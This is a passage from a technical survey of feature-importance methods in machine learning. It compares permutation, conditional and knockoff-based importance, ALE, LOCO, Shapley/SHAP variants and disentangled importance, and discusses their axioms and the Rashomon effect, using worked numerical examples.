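Forests make errors for a different reason. Suppose the outcome depends only on X1, but X2 is closely correlated with X1. In the training data, a split on X2 separates high outcomes from low ones almost as well as a split on X1. Because a forest varies the cases and features available to each tree, some trees split on X1 and others on X2. This hardly affects predictions for real cases. But for a shuffled case with a high X1 and a low X2, the two kinds of tree give different predictions, so the forest's average prediction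 changes with X2 even though the outcome does not.

That explains why an irrelevant feature receives credit. In the ten-feature test, X1 and X2 both matter, and another effect raises both their scores. Because they are strongly correlated, the variance of X1 + X2 is about 3.8 times that of a single feature, compared with 2 times for an independent pair and 2.25 times for 1.5 X10. The trees therefore split on the pair more often and fit its effect more closely, while flattening the effects of the other features.

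With neural networks, the problem is mostly that the scores vary from one trained network to another. The training data don't determine what a network does far from those data, so two networks that agree on real cases can differ widely on shuffled ones. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) reports a test in which networks were trained on 100 samples of 200 cases each, with two nearly identical features of almost equal importance. On average, permutation importance rated the two features about equally, but in the worst sample it gave them 0.20 and 0.93. This variation may explain why the network seemed to cause no problem in the repeat of the ten-feature test, which used 2,000 cases per sample and published only average scores. An auditor normally has one trained network and so can't average over several.

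### Too high or too low?

scikit-learn warns of the opposite error. When two features are correlated and one is shuffled, the model can still get much of the information from the other, so both may receive low scores. In its example, a forest trained on breast cancer data has so many near-duplicate features that a naive reading of the scores would suggest that none of them matters. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) likewise derives, for an additive model, that the scores of two features fall as their positive correlation rises.

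These findings are compatible with the Hooker and Mentch test because the two hold different things constant. Suppose two standardised features each have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome. If the features are independent, least squares gives each a weight of 0.6 and a permutation score of 0.72. If they have a correlation of 0.9, they largely repeat each other's information, so each gets a weight of only 0.32 and a score of 0.20. The Hooker and Mentch test instead fixes the weights, so a higher correlation between X1 and X2 makes each of them a better predictor of the outcome. Whether a score is too high or too low depends on whether one compares it with the feature's weight or its association with the outcome.

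*MDA for random forests* (2021) shows that the main random forest packages define permutation importance differently and that their scores converge to different quantities as the data grow. Each of these quantities has three parts, two of which relate to standard measures of a feature's contribution to the variance. The third grows with the dependence among features, and more data will not remove it. The paper's own measure instead estimates how much accuracy the forest would lose if it were retrained without the feature, using a fraction of the computation that retraining would take.

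### Shuffling among similar cases

The obvious remedy is conditional permutation, which would shuffle pregnancy values only among women. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) justify this method by noting that an ordinary permutation score can be positive because the feature is related to the outcome or because it is related to the other features, and only the first is of interest. A conditional score should be zero whenever the feature adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide.

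Their algorithm works on one tree at a time. It measures the tree's accuracy on the cases left out of its training sample. It then divides these cases into cells, using the thresholds at which the tree splits the features correlated with the one under study. It shuffles the values of the feature under study only within each cell and measures the accuracy again. Finally, it averages the loss in accuracy over all trees.

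Strobl and colleagues tested this on twelve features. The first four had pairwise correlations of 0.9 and weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were independent, with weights of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the last four had no effect. Over 500 repetitions, ordinary shuffling greatly overstated the importance of the correlated features. Conditional shuffling gave the correlated features with weight 5 almost the same importance as the independent ones with weight −5, but it still somewhat overstated the importance of the correlated features with weights of 2 and 0.

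That looks like success, but exact conditional shuffling would have given a quite different answer. For a linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is ρ, Zhu and Apley give the score as

Conditional permutation(j) = 2 wj² (1 − ρ²)

The factor 1 − ρ² appears because the feature can vary only a little once the other one is known. With three other correlated features, as in the simulation by Strobl and colleagues, the factor is only 0.13. A correlated feature with weight 5 should therefore have scored about an eighth as much as an independent one with weight −5, and less than the independent one with weight −2. The scores were probably nearly equal because the cells were too coarse to hold the other features fixed, so some of the overstatement from ordinary shuffling remained and offset the understatement from shuffling within cells.

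In the ten-feature test, the conditional score severely understates the importance of correlated features. Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that, under the true rule, the score of X1 falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with X2 rises from 0 to 0.9. X1 then ranks below X7, which scores about 0.04, although X1 has a weight of 1 and X7 a weight of 0.5. As the correlation approaches 1, the conditional scores of both X1 and X2 approach zero, even though the outcome depends on both.

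Researchers disagree about which error is worse. Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional scores, or retraining, because they regard predictions far from the data as meaningless. Zhu and Apley consider it just as bad to underrate an important feature. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* argues that high scores for correlated features can be useful. In genetic studies, for example, a cluster of high-scoring correlated markers may help locate the variant responsible. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, a letter to the editor, calls such scores "not outright wrong" because there are different concepts of importance, but notes that they may surprise people used to regression weights.

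Which method looks more accurate can depend on the standard used for true importance. In another simulation, Foote and Krizanc used two independent features and two blocks of three correlated features. Ordinary shuffling ranked the independent features last, while conditional shuffling ranked them first. Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional ranking as correct, but the outcome was apparently the plain sum of all eight features. Judged by their weights in that sum, the features would all be equally important, and both rankings would be wrong.

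The software package described in *xplainfi* (2026) also includes a middle option, "relative" importance, which holds only a chosen set of features fixed during the shuffle. If the set is empty, this is ordinary permutation importance, and if it contains all the other features, it is conditional importance. A hospital could hold sex fixed while it shuffles pregnancy, without also fixing every test result that a pregnancy changes.

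### Residuals and knockoffs

Cells become impractical when there are many features, because almost no two cases match on all of them. An alternative is to predict the feature from the others by regression, shuffle only the residuals (the parts the regression fails to predict), and add them back to the predictions. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) points out that this requires the residuals to be independent of the other features. They are if all the features are jointly Gaussian, but not in general. For instance, if rich neighbourhoods have a wider spread of incomes than poor ones, shuffling the residuals will give some residents of poor neighbourhoods incomes that nobody there has.

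Borgonovo and colleagues add a step to a residual method that Fisher and colleagues proposed as "conditional model reliance". They replace each feature's values with their ranks, map the ranks onto a bell curve, shuffle the residuals on this scale, and convert the results back. The new values always stay within the range of the original data. If the features are jointly Gaussian after the mapping, a form of dependence called a "Gaussian copula", the shuffled cases follow exactly the same distribution as the real ones.

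Borgonovo and colleagues apply the same mapping to knockoffs. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature, made without using the outcome, that can be swapped with the original without changing the joint distribution of the features. Instead of shuffling a feature, they replace it with its knockoff. In the ten-feature test, both methods came close to the correct conditional scores for the linear model and the network, but the forest's scores varied more.

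The paper also tested them on a well-known dataset of Boston house prices, with 506 cases and 13 features, and here the linear model was the one that failed. This model, a regression with added terms for products of features, was the most accurate of the three, explaining about 92% of the variance on test data. Ordinary shuffling ranked ZN, a zoning variable, as by far its most important feature, with a score of about 220. The variance of the prices is only 84, so shuffling ZN made the model much worse than guessing the average price. Hooker and Mentch's theorem does not cover product terms, which can grow very large when two features take values that never occur together. A forest cannot fail this way because it only averages outcomes in its training data, and its scores on these data changed little when the shuffling was restricted.

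SHAP had the same problem with this regression. For one house worth $8,800, with a predicted value of $6,000, it attributed +$448,000 to the property tax rate. Some of the predictions used to calculate that figure were around −$1 million.

Restricted shuffling reduced the score of ZN from 220 to 0.72 with residuals, but only to 54 with knockoffs. The two methods have the same theoretical guarantee and should agree if its assumption holds, so the 75-fold difference suggests that these data violate the assumption badly. Both methods would fail completely on the sine and cosine features from the earlier simulation. Knowing the cosine does not change the average of the sine, so the regression cannot use one to predict the other. The residual is then the whole feature, and shuffling it is the same as ordinary shuffling. For mixed or irregular data, *xplainfi* offers samplers based on decision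 trees, which do not assume a Gaussian form.

### Adding up small steps

Another approach is to avoid large changes to a feature, so that the model makes predictions only for inputs close to real cases. The accumulated local effects (ALE) method divides the feature's range into intervals. For each case, the analyst moves the feature from the lower to the upper edge of its interval and records the change in the prediction. The analyst then averages these changes within each interval and adds up the averages from one end of the range to the other. The resulting curve shows how the prediction depends on the feature.

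Zhu and Apley take the variance of this curve as the feature's importance. For a linear model, it equals the squared weight times the feature's variance, however correlated the features are. This is half the ordinary permutation score. But averaging within intervals can hide interactions. If a feature raises the prediction for half the cases and lowers it for the rest, the curve may be flat. Their full measure keeps the individual changes separate, links them across the intervals into many paths, and takes the variance over all the paths. A simple version links changes of similar size ("quantile" paths), and a more elaborate one links cases with similar values on the other features ("connected" paths).

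They tested these measures on 10,000 simulated cases with four features. X2 and X3 had a correlation of 0.9. X1 and X2 were equally important, X3 mattered less because it was not part of an interaction, and X4 had no effect. The network and the forest were equally accurate on real data. The table gives the square roots of the scores, so only the pattern within each row is comparable.

| Model and measure | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
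| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network, ordinary permutation | 2.31 | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.03 |
| Forest, ordinary permutation | 2.29 | 1.87 | 2.01 | 0.15 |
| Network, connected paths | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.14 | 0.02 |
| Forest, connected paths | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.24 | 0.04 |
| Forest, quantile paths | 2.17 | 2.14 | 1.77 | 0.21 |

With ordinary permutation, the forest's scores ranked X3 above X2, while connected paths gave the right pattern for both models. Quantile paths inflated the forest's scores, because a forest's predictions change in jumps and this method joins the largest jumps together. The connected version took about three seconds per feature on a laptop, compared with 10 to 60 seconds for 50 rounds of shuffling. These are good results, although the developers designed the tests and chose what counted as a correct answer. Small steps also do not help with every feature. For a yes-or-no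 feature such as pregnancy, the smallest step is the whole change, and applying it to a man still produces a pregnant man.

Borgonovo and colleagues also built two importance scores from ALE steps, but these worked less well. The first averages the squared changes without adding them up along the range, so it shrinks as the intervals get narrower. In the ten-feature test, both its values and its ranking were far from the correct ones. The second divides each change by the width of the step, which gives a slope. It assigned X1 and X2 the same importance as X3, X4 and X5, as if there were no correlation. Its scores for X1 and X2 are about five times too high compared with the conditional scores that Borgonovo and colleagues use as the truth. But Zhu and Apley think an importance measure should score all five features equally, since each has a weight of 1.

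## Dropping features and averaging over subsets: LOCO and Shapley values

Drop-and-refit importance, or LOCO, compares the original model with one trained without the feature. Both models make predictions only for real people, so the calculation includes no artificial cases such as pregnant men. LOCO does require training a new model for every feature.

### What a dropped feature costs

Statisticians usually study this score for the best possible models, which predict the average outcome for cases with given features. Suppose that the best rule is linear, with weights w1, …, wd on d features. A model without Xj has to make do with the value of Xj that the other features would lead one to expect. Its predictions therefore differ from the full model's by wj times the part of Xj that the others cannot predict. The rise in squared error is the average square of this difference:

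LOCO(j) = wj² × E[(Xj − E[Xj | X−j])²]

This score is the feature's squared weight times the part of its variance that the other features don't explain. For the loan applicants, this gives income its earlier score of 0.19. The weight is set by the rule, but the unexplained variance depends on the population, so in a city where income and neighbourhood income had a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.9, income would score 0.75 under the same rule.

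The formula gives half the conditional permutation score from the previous section. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, show that this also holds for non-linear rules, provided that the loss is squared error and the model is the best one possible. The factor of two arises because conditional shuffling replaces a value with a second, independent draw from similar cases, and the average squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance. They conclude that the usual division between retraining and perturbation methods is misleading, since both can estimate the same quantity. That is a good argument for a scientist, who uses the model to learn about the world. An auditor usually has an imperfect model that is already in use, and the two kinds of method can then give different results, because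 shuffling tests that model while retraining replaces it.

### Shapley values as averages of LOCO scores

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, show that global Shapley values consist of the same ingredients. Let the payoff of a subset of features be the reduction in prediction error that the best model using only those features achieves. What feature j adds when it joins a subset S is then its LOCO score in the smaller model that contains S and j. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these scores:

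Shapley(j) = Σ qS × LOCO(j in S ∪ {j}), where qS = 1 / (d × C(d − 1, |S|))

The sum runs over all subsets S of the other features, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S. Each size therefore gets the same total weight, 1/d.

With three features, the model that contains only income gets a weight of one third, the two models that pair income with another feature get one sixth each, and the full model gets one third. Income's LOCO score is 1.00 in the income-only model, 1.00 when paired with years in the job, 0.19 when paired with neighbourhood income, and 0.19 in the full model, which is the ordinary LOCO score. The weighted average is 0.595, as in the earlier table.

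Verdinelli and Wasserman think that the averaging adds a lot of complexity and expense but little of value. They make their case with a simple model in which all features have variance 1:

Y = βX1 + γX2 + γX3 + … + γXd + noise

They ask how important X1 is when the features are either independent or identical:

| Case | Weights | Features | LOCO of X1 | Shapley value of X1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
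| 1 | only β is nonzero | independent | β² | β² |
| 2 | only β is nonzero | identical | 0 | β²/d |
| 3 | β is zero, γ is not | independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | β is zero, γ is not | identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

In Case 2, the outcome depends on X1 alone, but LOCO assigns it zero importance because any of its copies can take its place. Its Shapley value is also close to zero if it has many copies. In Case 4, the rule does not contain X1, yet its Shapley value can be large. Verdinelli and Wasserman call such effects "correlation distortion" and conclude that both measures can mislead.

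The preprint of their paper gives the Shapley value in Case 4 as γ²d², which cannot be right. When all the features equal one variable X, the outcome is γ(d − 1)X plus noise, and the features can explain a variance of γ²(d − 1)². The first feature added explains all of this variance, and the rest add nothing. X1 comes first in 1/d of the orderings, so its Shapley value is γ²(d − 1)²/d. With ten features and γ = 1, this is 8.1, a tenth of the explainable variance of 81, whereas the misprinted formula gives each feature 100. The corrected value still grows almost in proportion to the number of features, so the paper's point holds.

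If β in Case 2 equals γ(d − 1) in Case 4, the two cases produce exactly the same data, so no method that learns from data could credit X1 in one and not in the other. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that the importance of X1 cannot be estimated in Case 2, and they prefer this answer to a small number that suggests X1 doesn't matter. The complaint about Case 4 is stronger when the features are nearly identical. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, enough data would show which one the outcome depends on, but the Shapley value would still give 49% of the credit to the other.

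### Four axioms and their critics

Much of the appeal of Shapley values comes from a theorem. Shapley proved that his formula is the only way of dividing a payoff that meets four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the payoff of the whole group.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every subset get the same share.
- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any subset gets nothing.
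- **Linearity:** if two games are added together, so are each player's shares.

These are sensible rules for dividing money, and *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) explains what they mean for a model's prediction. For instance, efficiency means that the explanation accounts for the whole prediction, and linearity means that the explanation of a combined model, such as an average of several models, is the same combination of the individual models' explanations.

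Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that feature importance should follow the rules behind Shapley values. Most subsets of features make poor models, and it isn't obvious why the importance of income should depend on how much it would improve a model that nobody would use. A LOCO score is also easier to interpret, since it is the rise in error when a feature is dropped, while a user could not easily explain what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. The number of subsets needed to estimate a Shapley value accurately grows in proportion to the number of cases, so an analyst may have to fit thousands of models.

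They also question efficiency, since importance need not add up when features interact. In the earlier example, the outcome occurs exactly when two coin flips differ. Its variance is 0.25, and dropping either flip makes it unpredictable, so each flip has a LOCO score of 0.25 and the scores add up to twice the variance. Shapley values give each flip 0.125, which makes the total correct but is only half the loss from dropping either flip. *iLOCO* (Little, Zheng and Allen, 2025) instead extends LOCO to score the interaction between two features directly.

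The main defence of Shapley values is that they share credit among correlated features. If two features are near-duplicates, LOCO gives both a score close to zero, and an analyst who therefore removed both could lose most of the model's accuracy. Shapley values give both a positive score. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that Shapley values share credit but deny that this solves the problem, because the shares depend on how many duplicates the dataset contains. In the loan example without the neighbourhood feature, income has a Shapley value of 1.00 and years in the job 0.36. With three identical income columns, each would get 0.33 and rank below years in the job, even though the applicants were the same.

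For some purposes, though, the user wants credit to be shared among correlated features. *Disentangled Feature Importance* gives the examples of monitoring which correlated inputs carry predictive signal and diagnosing whether some act as proxies. The objection is more serious for someone who wants the shortest list of useful features, or who reads a positive score as proof that the rule contains the feature.

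Verdinelli and Wasserman do see some value in looking at smaller models. They sketch a modified Shapley value that gives more weight to subsets that predict well and are nearly independent of the feature under study. In their two examples, this value came closer than LOCO did to a score free of distortion from correlation. They offer it only as a proof of concept.

### Marginal or conditional SHAP?

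The dispute over SHAP is about whether missing features should take values from the whole population (marginal replacement) or from similar cases (conditional replacement). Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that Shapley's theorem cannot settle this, because it only specifies how to divide a payoff that has already been chosen. Different choices of payoff give very different results for the same prediction.

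*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference with two features, x1 and x2, that are always equal and are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The model returns x1 and ignores x2. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. Marginal SHAP attributes all of this to x1. With conditional replacement, knowing x2 reveals x1, so whichever feature comes first gets the full 0.5, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25.

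This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom concerns the payoff, and under conditional replacement x2 does add to the payoff when it joins first. Users probably have in mind a different guarantee, that a feature the model ignores gets zero, which marginal SHAP provides but conditional SHAP doesn't.

Other models make exactly the same predictions on these data, and comparing them shows what each side is worried about. The scores are for the case where both features are 1:

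| Model | Marginal SHAP (x1, x2) | Conditional SHAP (x1, x2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x2 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 101x1 − 100x2 | 50.5, −50 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Conditional SHAP gives these models the same scores because it depends only on their predictions for cases that occur. Marginal SHAP gives them different scores, but only because it also uses predictions for cases where one feature is 0 and the other is 1, which never occur. For the last model, those predictions are 101 and −100, which makes the scores far too large for a model that predicts only 0 or 1 in cases that occur.

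Janzing and colleagues defend marginal replacement with a causal argument. They distinguish a feature of the applicant from the number that somebody enters into the program. Income and neighbourhood are linked in the world, but changing the income field on a form does not change the neighbourhood field. If some inputs are set to given values and the rest keep their usual joint distribution, the model's average output is the marginal average. This argument requires no causal knowledge of the world, only the fact that the inputs determine the output. They therefore advise against changing SHAP to approximate the conditional average more closely, because they regard that average as the wrong target.

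Sundararajan and Najmi also criticise conditional replacement, partly because it could mislead a fairness review. If conditional SHAP gives a large score to a protected attribute that the model does not use, a reviewer may wrongly believe that the model is sensitive to it. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a sparse linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

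Their second criticism concerns how conditional averages are estimated. The simplest way is to average over the training cases that match the known features. When measurements are precise, often no other patient matches, so one known value identifies the patient and the first feature added gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data gave sex and body mass index identical scores. Counting similar values as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be.

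Baseline Shapley fills in missing features with values from one chosen reference case, so there is no distribution to estimate. A feature the model doesn't use always gets a score of zero. However, the scores depend on the reference case, and mixing an applicant's values with someone else's can produce a combination as impossible as a shuffled row.

Impossible inputs can also hide a feature that a model does use. If the model instead returned x1, plus 10 whenever the two inputs differ, x2 would have a marginal SHAP value of zero in every real case. Real inputs are either both 0 or both 1, and either way x2 adds 5 to the payoff if it joins first and subtracts 5 if it joins second. Yet changing x2 alone would move the prediction by 10. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that randomly shuffling each column's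 values independently before computing SHAP values makes it safe to discard features with low aggregate scores. In this example, the inputs would differ in half the shuffled rows, and x2 would score 2.5 in absolute value in every row.

Chen and colleagues describe the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP as one between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". Marginal SHAP did better in their loan experiment, and conditional SHAP did better in their gene experiment. They think most explanations should be true to the model, including those for rejected loan applicants. They also found that a biologist may not need conditional SHAP. When they replaced the sparse model in the gene experiment with an "elastic net", a linear model that spreads weight over groups of correlated genes, marginal SHAP recovered more of the true genes than before and did about as well as conditional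 SHAP. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop.

Researchers have not agreed on a convention. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, even though Janzing and colleagues consider it a mistake. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input, so predictions for implausible inputs get little weight. But the scores then add up to a difference in this product rather than in predictions, which would be hard to explain to a loan applicant. The method guarantees a feature a score of zero only if neither the model nor the density depends on that feature.

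### Taking the correlation out

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three axioms for global importance. A feature should score zero exactly when the best prediction does not depend on it. Its score should not depend on how it is related to the other features. In a linear model, its score should be its squared weight. Neither LOCO nor the Shapley value satisfies the second axiom, called the correlation-free axiom.

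The simplest correction, normalised LOCO, divides a feature's LOCO score by the part of its variance that the other features don't explain. In a linear model, the LOCO score is the squared weight times this unexplained variance, so the division leaves the squared weight. In the loan example, income's score rises from 0.19 to 0.19/0.19 = 1, which puts it back ahead of years in the job, at 0.36.

In a non-linear model, the correction can overshoot. Suppose the outcome is the square of X1, and X1 and X2 are standardised Gaussian features with correlation ρ. The LOCO score of X1 is 2(1 − ρ⁴), and dividing it by 1 − ρ² gives 2(1 + ρ²). The normalised score rises from 2 when the features are independent to 3.6 at a correlation of 0.9, although the outcome is still the square of X1.

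Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, had already defined a score that does not change with the correlation between features. Decorrelated LOCO is the value LOCO would have if the feature were independent of all the others but the prediction rule were unchanged. To compute it, an analyst pairs each value of the feature with other people's values of the remaining features, averages the squared difference between each prediction and the prediction with the feature averaged out, and divides by the feature's variance. In the example with the square, the result is 2 at any correlation.

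These pairings bring back the implausible cases that LOCO had avoided. Verdinelli and Wasserman show the effect in a simulation where the outcome is 5W plus noise and a second feature is 3W² plus noise. Every real case lies close to a parabola, but most of the artificial pairs fall far from it, where the fitted model had no data to learn from. As a result, decorrelated LOCO came out much too low. Ordinary LOCO avoids this problem here because W² is the same whether W is positive or negative, so the second feature can't replace W.

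Decorrelated LOCO is also more sensitive to errors in the fitted model. Its bias shrinks only in proportion to the model's error, while LOCO's shrinks with the square of the error. A correction exists in theory, but it requires estimating the density of the features, which is hardest when they are strongly correlated. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the exercise a "Faustian bargain" and recommend normalised LOCO as the simplest and most reliable compromise.

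Even normalised LOCO depends on a good model. In another simulation, the outcome was 5W minus twice the sum of 20 other features, all equally correlated with each other and with W. Normalised LOCO should have been 25 at every level of correlation, but random forests gave lower estimates, and the gap widened as the correlation rose. Verdinelli and Wasserman found the same problem in three software packages. They fixed it by fitting a linear regression first and training the forest only on the residuals.

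Confidence intervals are also hard to construct when a feature's true importance is zero or close to it. All these scores are averages of squares, and as the true value approaches zero, their estimates stop following the bell curve that standard intervals assume. According to Verdinelli and Wasserman, no known interval is both valid for every true value and as narrow as it should be near zero. The available remedies widen the interval, so an auditor who wants to certify that a feature adds nothing can at best report that its importance is probably below some small number.

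### Disentangled importance

*Disentangled Feature Importance* is designed for the opposite purpose, to describe how correlated features carry a shared signal. It converts the features into new variables that are independent of each other, scores those variables, and distributes each score among the original features according to how strongly they depend on the new variable. The conversion requires several technical choices, such as how to penalize moving from the old variables to the new ones, and the scores are defined only relative to these choices.

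For a linear rule with standardised Gaussian features, the method reproduces a known way of dividing up the explained variance. Let R be the square root of the correlation matrix, i.e. the symmetric matrix that gives the correlation matrix when multiplied by itself. The independent variable number k gets the score ck², where ck is the k-th entry of R times the vector of weights. The original feature j then gets

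DFI(j) = Σk Rkj² ck²

If two features have correlation ρ and a rule uses only the first, with a weight of 1, the formula gives the first feature 1 − ρ²/2 and the second ρ²/2. The unused feature therefore gets 2% of the credit at a correlation of 0.2, 32% at 0.8 and 40.5% at 0.9.

These are exactly the Shapley shares that Iooss and Prieur derived. The two methods agree for any weights on two such features, even though *Disentangled Feature Importance* describes its own method as free of correlation distortion and Shapley values as only partly free of it. They can differ when there are more features. Disentangled importance has practical advantages, since it does not require retraining on many subsets and comes with a theory for confidence intervals.

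Larry Wasserman co-wrote both *Disentangled Feature Importance* and the paper criticizing Shapley values for crediting features that the rule does not contain. The two papers are compatible because their aims differ. *Disentangled Feature Importance* warns that its scores do not measure how much a feature would add to a model that already has the others, and it recommends LOCO-type scores for selecting features.

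### When should importance be zero?

Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a single requirement, the "minimal axiom": a feature's importance is zero if and only if the feature is independent of the outcome once all the other features are known. Such a feature adds no information about the outcome beyond what the others provide.

Shapley values do not meet this axiom. In a simulation by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, the outcome was a multiple of one feature, and a second feature had a correlation of 0.6 with the first. The second feature adds nothing once the first is known, but it still received a clearly positive Shapley value. In theory, its share is 0.6²/2, or 18%. A scientist who treats every positive score as a discovery would make a false discovery here. Disentangled importance meets the axiom for its new independent variables but not for the original features, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues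 criticise it for that failure.

LOCO, its normalised and decorrelated versions, and conditional permutation importance all pass. Ordinary permutation importance also passes, which is more surprising because Ewald and colleagues had linked it to a feature's association with the outcome on its own, since shuffling breaks all of the feature's links at once. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that the best possible model does not use a feature that adds nothing, so shuffling that feature has no effect. Confusingly, the same reasoning means that the marginal version of global Shapley values passes while the conditional version fails.

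The argument depends on the trained model being close to the best one. A random forest that splits on a useless near-duplicate, as in the previous section, gives that feature a positive score. Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that several kinds of model mostly relied on the informative features. However, the researchers know of no fully valid significance test for permutation importance, and a standard t-test produces too many false positives when features are highly correlated.

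The results also assume that features affect only the average outcome. Suppose two groups of borrowers repay the same amount on average, but repayments vary much more in one group. Group membership is informative about repayment, so the axiom requires a positive score. But it doesn't help predict the average, so LOCO with squared error gives it a score of zero. A bank that cares about risk would need a different loss function.

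The minimal axiom concerns only which features get zero, so it cannot settle how the others should rank. In the loan example, the measures in this section give these scores:

| Measure | Income | Neighbourhood | Years in job | Meets the minimal axiom | Same score at any correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOCO | 0.19 | 0 | 0.36 | yes | no |
| Normalised LOCO | 1 | 0 | 0.36 | yes | in linear models |
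| Decorrelated LOCO | 1 | 0 | 0.36 | yes | yes |
| Shapley, explained variance | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.36 | no | no |
| Disentangled importance | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.36 | no | no |

The first two measures both meet the minimal axiom, yet they rank income and years in the job differently. Reyero Lobo and colleagues see no need for a general answer about which matters more. In their example, the number of rooms and the floor area of a house carry much the same information about its price. Someone who wants to know what each measurement adds to the other should give both lower scores because they overlap. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this effect a distortion, but it is the correct result for that purpose. A hospital that wants to stop ordering redundant blood tests likewise needs to know what each test adds to the others.

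The correlation-free axiom suits a different purpose, describing how strongly the prediction responds to a feature regardless of the population. If a bank applies the same rule in a city with more mixed neighbourhoods, income's LOCO score rises, but its decorrelated score stays at 1.

The two axioms contradict each other when one feature exactly duplicates another. If a table lists income twice, neither column adds anything to the other, so the minimal axiom requires a score of zero for both. But if the rule multiplies the first column by 1, a correlation-free score that agrees with linear weights must give that column a score of 1. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid the conflict by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others. Near-duplicates satisfy this assumption, but their LOCO scores can be too close to zero to distinguish from it with any realistic amount of data, and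 their decorrelated scores depend on predictions for applicants with combinations of values that almost never occur.

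## Equally accurate models that rank features differently

An analyst who uses only one importance measure can still get different rankings by retraining the model. When features are correlated, there are often many models that predict about equally well but rely on different features from the correlated group.

Suppose the outcome in the loan example also contains noise with variance 1. The best linear model, here called the income model, still has weights of 1 on income, 0 on neighbourhood income and 0.6 on years in the job, and its mean squared error is now 1. A second model, the neighbourhood model, moves 0.7 of the weight from income to neighbourhood income, so its weights are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6. The two models' predictions differ by 0.7(X1 − X2), and the neighbourhood model's error is higher by the variance of that difference, which is 0.98(1 − ρ). If income and neighbourhood income were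 uncorrelated, its error would be 1.98, almost double the income model's. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 1.10, and at 0.99 it is 1.01, so close to the income model's that a test on 1,000 applicants would usually show no significant difference.

Leo Breiman named this disagreement among equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's error.

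### Reporting a range

Fisher and colleagues proposed reporting how much a feature's importance varies within this set. Their "model class reliance" is the range from the lowest to the highest permutation importance that the feature has in any model in the Rashomon set. If every linear model with an error of up to 1.10 counts as accurate enough, the ranges in the loan example are:

| Feature | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
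| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 1.37 to 2.63 | 0.21 to 5.59 |
| Neighbourhood income | 0 | −0.05 to 0.90 |

A score can fall slightly below zero because shuffling a feature improves some of the less accurate models. When the two features are independent, every accurate model relies heavily on income and none gains anything from the neighbourhood. When their correlation is 0.9, the ranges of their scores overlap, and the neighbourhood scores higher than income in some accurate models. In the neighbourhood model, for instance, the neighbourhood scores 0.88 and income 0.22.

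This could help an outsider who cannot inspect a bank's model but knows that it is linear and roughly how accurate it is, because the model's reliance on income must then lie within the range. If the low end is well above zero, every accurate model of that kind must rely on income. However, the range depends on the tolerance and the class of models, and finding its ends is a hard optimisation problem for flexible models such as neural networks. Separate ranges also hide trade-offs between features, so the table does not show that a model with very low reliance on income has to rely on the neighbourhood instead.

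### Why one ranking cannot fit every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask whether a single ranking could serve all these models. They want it to have three properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
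- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair of features, without ties.

Their theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models score some pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose the income model scores income above neighbourhood and the neighbourhood model does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to use the same order for both models. Whichever order it uses is therefore unfaithful to one of the models.

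The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each logical step. Their project contains 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms, but this theorem uses none of the axioms. It assumes only that two models disagree. Lean also exposed two contradictions in an early version of the axioms. Lean cannot show that the axioms describe real models, which matters for some of the numerical results below.

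The theorem nearly restates its condition, since a fixed ranking cannot match two models whose rankings contradict each other. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix that compares their result with Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. The more interesting question is when the condition holds.

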